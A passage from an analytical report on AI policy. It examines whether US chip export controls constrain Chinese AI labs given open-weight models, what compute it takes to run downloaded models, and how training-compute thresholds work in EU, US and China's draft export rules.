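Lau also predicted that the American controls would "speed up" China's chip industry, because every Chinese company would have to rely on domestic suppliers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts with a similar view, who expected the controls to reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing a stronger incentive to develop its own. If they are right, the delay Washington gains will eventually leave it with a stronger competitor.

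There are good reasons to expect some acceleration. Companies that can no longer rent Nvidia's chips will spend more on Chinese ones and assign more engineers to the software. Guaranteed customers also make it safer for chipmakers to build new factories. Wu said Alibaba's progress with domestic computing power was already ahead of its expectations, and that T-Head's current chips could train even very large models.

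But Chinese chipmakers already have more customers than they can supply. Ho said that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek had to wait more than a year for the latest chips. More sales can fund new factories, but chipmakers cannot quickly get advanced lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory. Wu did not expect T-Head's production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028.

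It is also unclear how much extra effort the new rule will cause. Beijing was already urging companies to buy Chinese chips while American policy still allowed licensed sales, so some of the investment that follows the rule would have happened anyway.

Whether the trade is worthwhile for Washington depends on when the extra compute matters most. If the next two or three years decide who leads in AI, a delay could be valuable even if it helps Huawei and T-Head in the 2030s. If the competition lasts for decades, losing the Chinese market could cost American chipmakers more than the delay is worth.

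## Can chip controls limit models that anyone can download?

Chip controls cannot stop people from copying a model once its developer has published the weights. They can still limit how many users a Chinese company can serve with that model, and how soon the company can train a better one.

### How open weights spread

DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip hours to train V3. Anyone can download the trained model, paying only for storage and an internet connection. US officials can block chip sales to a Chinese lab, but they do not control whether a student in Jakarta copies the model from a public website. DeepSeek cannot recall it either, because other people have copies and can post them again.

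Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on examples of a particular task. This takes far less compute than building a model from scratch. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives two examples. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a model for South-east Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese screen maker BOE used domestic open models to build one that finds and repairs defects on its production lines.

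A large open model can also be used to train smaller ones. Wu writes that within a month of R1's release, users ranging from cloud companies to neighbourhood offices were running versions with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The smaller versions were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

Licences rarely stop people from reusing Chinese open models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("For seven months, American open-source models have been copying China's homework") summarises a report from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese developers released 178 models with more than 20 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026, 81% of them under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Both licences allow people to modify, resell and republish a model.

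Users also don't need Nvidia's chips, because other chipmakers can adapt an open model to their own hardware. Tao notes that vLLM Ascend, a free program for running models on Huawei's chips, now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The American chipmaker AMD has uploaded many versions of very large models converted to run on its hardware.

The argument is strongest when the controls aim to stop a capability from spreading at all. They would then have to hold back every lab that might publish a model with that capability, because one release would give it to everyone else. Chinese state media make the same point more hopefully. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua article on Guangming Online, presents such models as a way to close a global "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries.

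### Who uses Chinese open models?

Chinese models have become the most popular open models in the world. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models and found that China overtook the United States in summer 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a similar lead across a wider range of models. Developers abroad also build on Chinese models. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) cites a South Korean think tank's count of 1,845 models that local developers published between January and August 2026.

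| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of leading language models by March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Share of downloads of new models in 2025 (The Decoder) | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Share of South Korean developers' new models built on each country's models, 2026 (Ma) | 49.3% | 35.9% |

In South Korea the Chinese share was only 1.2% in 2023. American organisations also build on Chinese models. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that they released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones.

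Most of China's lead in downloads comes from one company, Alibaba. Its Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models that Lambert and Brand counted, and about 95% of the South Korean models built on Chinese ones are based on Qwen. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, including some small enough to run on a laptop.

The larger Chinese models do better on services that run models for paying customers. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek's models generated 31.1% of the tokens from the ten most popular open models on OpenRouter in January 2026, followed by the phone maker Xiaomi's with 27.2%. By autumn, the latest models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, the maker of GLM, together handled about a fifth of agent-related requests there, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) ("Hugging Face report: Chinese models lead open-source AI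 worldwide, two to five months behind closed models"). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the highest-ranked open model on Agent Arena, which scores models on how well they complete real users' tasks, but is 13th overall.

These figures are only a rough measure of how much a model is used. They can be too high, because Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, including repeated requests from automated tests. They can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and then run it for a million customers. Two Chinese accounts of what is apparently the same Hugging Face report also give different totals for Qwen. Zhang Weilan (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, gives 3 billion downloads in six months, while 华尔街见闻 gives 2.045 billion.

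Download totals also mostly reflect small models rather than the most capable ones. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. Some large Chinese models are less popular than their reputation suggests. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size. DeepSeek's V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 fell well short of their targets, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times theirs.

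OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. People's Daily reports that OpenRouter users ran 119.1 trillion tokens through Chinese models in the week of 9 November, or about 17 trillion a day. The same article puts usage within China at more than 500 trillion tokens a day, about 30 times as much.

Still, the best open models come close to the best closed ones on some tests. 凤凰网 reports that they reach a given overall score two to five months later, sometimes at a tenth of the price. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, against 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, where DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most of the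 other open models scored below 10%.

### How many chips does a downloaded model need?

Before a model can answer anything, its weights must fit into the memory of the chips that run it:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 8 bits per parameter, V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so V3 needs at least nine of them, one more than a standard server holds. Users can shrink a model by rounding its weights to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

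| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | H100s at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H100s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 1 | 14 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 9 | 336 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 35 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

*These are minimum figures for the weights alone. Storing users' conversations takes more memory.*

At 4 bits, the Qwen model fits on a good gaming graphics card, so controls on data-centre chips have no effect on its users. K3.1 Pro is much harder to run. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* ("Moonshot opens the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, which tops Agent Arena's open models"), points out that being able to download a model is very different from being able to run it, and that one machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance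 of running this one. Hobbyists have still made compressed versions of the earlier Kimi K3, which is the same size, and they can spread a large model over several machines if they accept slow answers.

An organisation with a modest budget can run even K3.1 Pro. Three servers with eight H100s each would hold the 4-bit version. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for each H800, renting them would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. The new American rule on remote access begins to apply at about 750 chips, far more than the 24 needed here.

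Serving the public is a different matter. Take the service imagined earlier, which uses V3 to answer a billion questions a day with 1,000 tokens each. Suppose each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second across all the users it serves. The service would need:

10^12 tokens a day ÷ (2,000 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 5,800 chips

If demand at the busiest time of day is twice the average, the number of chips rises to about 11,600. If users also switch from short questions to agents that write ten times as much, it rises to about 116,000. The speed of 2,000 tokens a second is an assumption, and better software or a more efficient model would reduce all these numbers. But the company would still need thousands of chips, while a single user needs nine.

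At the same speed, generating 500 trillion tokens a day would take 2.9 million chips. China's real need is much smaller. Many of those tokens are input, which chips process faster than they generate output, and many come from models smaller than V3. Even a tenth of that would be 290,000 chips, equal to about a third of the computing power Huawei is adding in 2026.

Some supporters of open models accept this. Xiong Jie and Sérgio Amadeu praised DeepSeek for giving poorer countries access to a world-class model, but they also wrote in an essay for the Chinese site Guancha that openness does not provide the computing infrastructure needed to train and run models. In *DeepRethink*, Roachell (2025) argued that a developer trains a model once but needs chips for as long as people use it, so controls on inference chips would do more than controls on training chips.

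### What can chip controls still achieve?

If Washington mainly wants to slow the training of China's most advanced models, open weights do little to undermine chip controls, because a lab has the weights only after it has used the compute to train them. The next model needs another training run. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says this took substantially more compute than K3's own later training.

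Most of the compute used to train leading open models still seems to come from Nvidia. According to 凤凰网, the training hardware is unknown for about half of these models, and 41.6% were trained on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's share is therefore more than 80% among the models whose hardware is known.

Users' engagement with a new open model also fades quickly, lasting about six weeks on average (Hugging Face, 2026). Small models that do a simple job, such as sorting documents, may stay in use for years. But a lab that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep training new models, and if controls slow it down, publishing its last model will not help it catch up.

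Openness saves Chinese labs some work because they can start from each other's models and copy each other's methods. Liang has reportedly complained that too many Chinese companies train their own large models, which suggests that they make limited use of each other's work. American labs can read the same papers and download the same weights, so openness gives China no clear advantage over them.

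Whether chip controls limit how widely Chinese companies can deploy AI depends on where the users are. Inside China, a shortage of chips limits how many people a company can serve, whether or not it has published its model. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Tao that companies that had planned to run models on Nvidia's H200 would have to revise their plans now that Nvidia has stopped shipping it.

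The controls hardly limit the use of Chinese models outside China. An American or European cloud company can download GLM or Kimi and run it on Nvidia chips that it bought without difficulty. The cloud company then earns the fees and holds the customers' data, so Washington may not mind much. But chip controls will not keep the world from depending on Chinese models. Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, told Zhang Weilan that adoption was accelerating despite the export controls, and the figures support him on this point.

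Chip controls are least useful when the goal is to keep a dangerous capability from everyone. They may delay the first open model that has it, and a few extra months could help defenders prepare. Once the model is published, though, causing harm may take few chips. A company needs thousands of chips to serve the public, but a group that wants help with a single cyberattack needs only one working copy of the model. A group that rents 24 chips to run that copy will go undetected under controls that target large buyers.

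The stated purpose of the American chip rules is to limit China's access to chips and the AI that depends on them, and was never to deny a capability to everyone. The rules could still be slowing Chinese training even if a model spreads around the world, but governments worried about what anyone might do with a published model need another way to address that risk.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

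A company may have reasons other than profit to publish a model that cost millions of dollars to train. In the 2024 interview that Xiong and Amadeu quote, Liang called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that engineers feel a great sense of achievement when others follow their work, and that giving work away brings a company honour and makes it more attractive.

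Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that many Chinese engineers had learned from Western open-source software and wanted the West to use theirs in return. He said they also felt that people usually attributed Chinese advances to cheating or stealing. Xu thought this pride helped DeepSeek recruit, since many engineers will accept a lower salary to work on open-source projects. High-Flyer's profits meant DeepSeek did not have to earn money from its models.

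Other companies have more ordinary commercial reasons. A developer can give away the weights and charge for running the model, for fine-tuning it or for agents built on it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which open release and low prices attract users, whose work helps improve the models and bring in more users. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* likewise describes openness as part of a strategy for large-scale deployment.

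Open weights also help Chinese companies reach customers who would not trust them with data. A German bank might never send customer records to a server in Hangzhou, but it could run Qwen on its own machines. The developer earns little directly from such a customer, but it gains a reputation and more programmers who know its models.

The chip shortage may be another reason Chinese companies release their models openly. A company without enough chips to serve the whole world loses fewer sales by letting foreign cloud companies run its model than a company with enough chips would. If so, the export controls have encouraged the open releases that Chinese commentators say make the controls futile.

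### Will Chinese models stay open?

Open models became the norm in China only recently. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025, and MiniMax also moved from closed models to open ones after R1's success. Since these companies changed their policies so quickly, they could also return to closed models.

Xu expected DeepSeek to keep its unusual independence for another year or two, and was unsure whether it could publish its models forever. By mid-2026, DeepSeek was already raising money from outside investors, who will eventually want a return. Z.ai and MiniMax have had shareholders to satisfy since they listed on the stock market.

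Moonshot now briefly delays releasing its models' weights. It launched K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November, so Moonshot had the model to itself for less than two weeks. Even so, Hugging Face's figure of six weeks for average engagement suggests that early sales may be worth a lot. The model's Hugging Face page shows that Moonshot also wrote its own licence instead of using a standard one such as the MIT licence.

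As models grow, companies could become more or less willing to publish them. Larger models cost more to train, which gives companies a stronger reason to keep them private. But few customers can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on their own machines, so a developer loses fewer sales by publishing it than by publishing a small one.

The Chinese government may also decide that some models are too capable to publish. In mid-2026 Reuters reportedly found that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to advanced Chinese models. The consultant Paul Triolo thought the headline went too far and officials were only holding early discussions with the labs, as he explained in aiproem's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*. He linked their interest to models' growing abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to the idea of releasing models in tiers. He expected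 the government to do something eventually.

Competition may keep many models open for now, because a Chinese lab that stopped releasing its models could lose developers to American rivals or to Qwen. In August 2026, Meta and Nvidia each released an open model of about 30 billion parameters designed to run on local machines, and the American start-up Thinking Machines has published one with 952 billion.

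If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models openly, chip controls would gain some of the effect they now lose because anyone can download those models. Foreign customers would have to use servers that the developer owned, rented or licensed, so a chip shortage could limit its business abroad as well as at home. The models already published would remain available, but they would fall further behind with each new closed release.

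## Do training-compute thresholds still pick out the models that matter?

Thresholds based on training compute still catch many of the most powerful models, but they can miss very good ones. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations in American state laws, yet it was competitive with the best American models of its time. China's government still seems to find such thresholds useful, since in October 2026 it proposed one of 10^26 operations for its own export rules.

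### A cheap first filter

Developers release far more models than regulators could examine closely. A training-compute threshold lets regulators concentrate on a few. A model that crosses the threshold warrants a check, but it isn't necessarily dangerous.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using a compute threshold as an initial filter, but not to determine which safety measures a model needs. Compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check the figure against the chips and time a developer used. Developers also can't easily cut compute sharply without getting a worse model, though better algorithms make this easier every year.

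A threshold that is too low wastes the time of harmless models' developers on tests and paperwork, while one that is too high may let a dangerous model reach the public without special checks. The second mistake is usually worse, so a cautious regulator would accept some false alarms.

In one early comparison, a regulator who looked only at the EU's compute threshold would have examined the weaker model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above the threshold, while V3, which outperformed it in most of DeepSeek's tests, is below.

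DeepSeek published V3's active parameter count and the amount of text it was trained on, so anyone could work out whether the model exceeded the compute threshold. But for the leading closed models, regulators depend on what the companies tell them.

### What the count leaves out

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to work. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. The formula for training compute gives:

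- Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model used about a fifth of the compute, so compute is a poor way to rank models of different ages. It may still work for models released at about the same time.

Developers can also improve a model cheaply after its main training run, for example by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts or giving it access to software tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed such improvements and found that most raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A gain equivalent to five times the compute would make V3 perform like a model trained with about 1.7 × 10^25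 FLOP, well above the European threshold, while hardly changing the compute actually used to train it.

DeepSeek's recent work fits this pattern. According to Dolphin Research's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) ("Squeezed by policy and competition, does the future of Chinese models lie with Ascend?"), an update to V4.1-Flash on 17 October kept the same architecture but raised the model's score on the DeepSWE programming test from 74.2% to 77.0%. The cost of a typical agent task fell from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan. The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed, so the improvement was useful but narrow.

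Distillation can cost even less. Suppose the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to improve a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 5,000 tokens, and the model went through them twice. The extra training would have taken:

6 × 32 billion × 8 billion tokens ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is less than one six-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The figure is slightly misleading, because training Qwen and R1 had already taken far more compute, but a regulator who counts only the new training will overlook that earlier compute.

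Training compute also leaves out how much computation a model uses to answer. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI in 2023 that developers could often cut training compute about tenfold, without losing performance, by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer. A user willing to wait longer for answers could therefore get much better results from a model below the threshold. Nor does training compute measure how many copies of a model a company runs.

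Some laws already count compute used outside the main training run. The EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, and California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before amendments brought it closer to California's law, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. These provisions cover expensive shortcuts but would miss the Qwen example, which would have cost a few thousand dollars at most.

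It is even harder for a compute threshold to cover outsiders who improve a downloaded model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek's V3, a third is about 930,000 chip hours. DeepSeek needed only 147,000 to turn V3 into R1, so another company could have done the same without taking on those duties.

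### Where recent Chinese models fall

The table compares Chinese models with three thresholds, including one based on parameters from China's draft export rules. The compute figures cover only the main training run.

| Model | Approximate training compute | EU: 10^25 FLOP | US states: 10^26 operations | China's draft: 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Below |
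| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Borderline | Below | Below |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 1.7 to 4.2 × 10^25 | Probably above | Probably below | Above |

Before its later training stages, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was already within 3% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The EU counts those stages too, so the model has almost certainly crossed the threshold. V4.1-Flash would reach it only if its later training took more compute than its main run. The threshold therefore probably covers V4-Pro but not V4.1-Flash, the better model that replaced it.

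The range for Kimi K3 is a rough calculation from its 2.8 trillion parameters. It assumes that K3 uses between 3% (V4-Pro's share) and 5.5% (V3's share) of them for each token, and that Moonshot trained it on 33 to 45 trillion tokens. K3's training compute could be below the European threshold if the model uses a much smaller share of its parameters for each token. Reaching 10^26 FLOP on 33 trillion tokens would have required about 500 billion active parameters, far more than the tens of billions that Liang reportedly gave for the best Chinese models.

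These models are therefore unlikely to meet the definition of a frontier model in California or New York. Both states also reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. DeepSeek may soon pass that threshold, since Dolphin Research puts its annualised revenue at 6.7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion), but its models would probably still fall outside the definition.

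### Should the threshold rise or fall?

The EU's negotiators agreed on a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The usual reply to critics such as Hooker is that regulators can update the number, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on what they want to catch.

If they want to catch every model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the threshold must fall as algorithms improve. At a threefold gain each year, by December 2026 it would be:

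10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

If they want to catch models as close to the frontier as those of 2023, the threshold must rise with the largest training runs. At fourfold growth each year, it would be:

10^25 × 4^3 ≈ 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The lower threshold would cover Llama 3 8B, a model that runs on a laptop, along with many others that few people worry about. The higher one would miss every model in the table. It might also miss the leading American models. If they have 800 billion active parameters each, as Liang reportedly estimated, training one on 33 trillion tokens would take only about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

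A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker suggested similar thresholds that move with the distribution of compute among new models.

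A relative threshold keeps the work manageable and follows the frontier automatically. But it would stop covering a given level of capability once the frontier had moved past it, even if that level was still dangerous. This matters most for open models, because more people can afford to run them as chips get cheaper.

Regulators could also set the threshold in effective compute, so that a more efficiently trained model would count as using more compute. They would then have to agree on how much more efficient it was, but estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that a developer could dispute almost any figure.

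Testing what models can do would be more direct than measuring their training compute. Capability tests would have detected DeepSeek-V3's strength in mathematics regardless of how much compute its training used. But nobody can run them before the model exists, and developers can tune models to well-known tests. Different kinds of models also need different tests, just as they can need different compute thresholds. Biden's 2023 executive order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

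Another criterion is the number of users, since a flaw in a popular model can affect more people. The European Commission can already consider this for models below 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Act presumes wide reach once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting registered users works better for OpenAI's services than for a model like V3, because companies can download V3 without registering with DeepSeek.

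Training compute remains useful for deciding which developers must run tests and report the results to a regulator, because a regulator who ignored it would have little warning before a much larger model appeared. But a regulator who relied on compute alone would have missed DeepSeek-V3.

### How the law treats published weights

The US diffusion rule of January 2025 introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to *人工智能扩散框架* (2025) ("The AI diffusion framework"), a translation of the rule's main points by the Chinese think tank CCID. The rule would have required a licence to send the weights of such models to many countries if they were trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted weights that a developer had published.

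The exemption was practical because requiring a licence achieves little when a foreign customer can simply download the weights. BIS also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, when it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one. Each stronger open release, including any from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, would therefore have freed some closed models from American export controls. This never happened because BIS did not enforce the rule.

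In the EU, by contrast, developers of genuinely open models below the systemic-risk threshold do not have to give regulators and other companies the usual technical documents, or appoint an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Above the threshold, developers of open models have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

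Some of those duties make little sense once the weights are public. Protecting a model from theft is pointless when anyone may copy it. The developer may never hear of a serious incident involving a copy on someone else's server, and cannot correct that copy. Testing before release is the duty that still works, because the developer can decide not to publish the model.

This makes mistakes at the threshold more serious for open models. Regulators who overlook a closed model can examine it later and make the developer change it, but if the model is open, people will keep the copies they already have.

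### China's own threshold

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The announcement, 商务部 (2026), covers 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries invited comments until 15 November but required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

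The announcement itself contains no size limit. The limits are in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out item by item. A large model needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

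The draft also uses criteria other than size. Models trained on what the government calls "important data" need a licence whatever their size, and those trained on "core data" may not leave the country. For agents, the conditions include the ability to break a task into at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents or choose among at least 200 tools. The agent conditions are meant to measure what a system can do when it runs, which training compute does not measure.

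Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* ("The commerce ministry explains the revision of China's export technology catalogue", 2026) reports how the ministry would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offering the model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls on large models |
| Using weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
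| Publishing the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Running the model on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installations of the model abroad | Licence required |

Open release therefore remains easy, but new releases are not completely exempt. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?") reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published models and licensed them for use abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, describes Yuyuan Tantian as a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. An automatic licence gives officials advance notice and a procedure they could tighten later, though it does not hold back a release.

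Analysts disagree about what the draft means for Kimi K3. Rong Zhihui (2026), in the magazine South Reviews, thinks it will have little effect on open models such as K3 because their weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters but is closed, so that exemption does not cover it. Dolphin Research expects the draft to hurt Moonshot's sales of K3 through Amazon's cloud service, where another company hosts the model and pays Moonshot a share of the revenue. Both could be right if officials treat public weights separately from commercial licensing deals. The ministry has not named any models.

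The parameter limit is much stricter than the compute limit. Under the same assumptions as for K3, training a model with exactly 2 trillion parameters would take between 1.2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 12% to 30% of 10^26 FLOP, much closer to the European threshold than to the American one.

Parameters are easy to count, but they are a worse guide to capability than compute. V4.1-Flash has about a third as many parameters as V4-Pro and performs better. A company could also stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and train the model for longer. The top-ten condition would catch some of these models and adjusts as AI improves, but which models it catches depends on the ranking used. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 13th on Agent Arena, so under that ranking only its size would bring it under the draft.

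The ministry has promised to update the list and remove technologies that are no longer advanced, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) ("Two ministries propose to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power"). This suggests the threshold would rise with the frontier. A rising threshold suits a government that wants to keep its most valuable technology at home, but a regulator worried about a particular danger would need the threshold to fall as algorithms improved.

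### What this means for the claim about scale

Yuyuan Tantian defends the thresholds much as Heim and Koessler do, arguing that clear limits spare companies from guessing what regulators want and let the government direct its limited resources at real risks. In the same commentary, it argues that open models undermine the American belief that advanced AI is safe only in a few hands, since testing a model for dangers takes far less compute than training one. A government can favour open models and still use size to decide which ones to monitor without contradicting itself.

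China's export limits based on a model's size and training compute are hard to reconcile with the claim that scale no longer matters. If size and compute were no guide to a model's value, officials would have no reason to base export controls on them. Chinese analysts told Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the control list was necessary to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

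The 10^26 threshold may be weaker evidence of Chinese thinking than it seems, since the ministry said it had drawn on international practice and could have taken the number from American rules. By adding the top-ten condition, officials also acknowledged that a smaller model could be just as valuable. The draft uses scale as one of several signs that a model is important.

Efficiency kept DeepSeek-V3's training compute below the European threshold, but compute still explained most of the difference in performance among the frontier models that Mertens and colleagues studied. A threshold is therefore more likely to cover the year's best model than a model trained with less compute that matches last year's best.

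Chinese developers are still building larger models. If DeepSeek's largest main training run keeps growing as fast as it did between V3 and V4-Pro, it will pass 10^26 FLOP in early 2029. According to Dolphin Research, most released Chinese models have fewer than 1 trillion parameters, but a growing number of those in development have 3 trillion or more.
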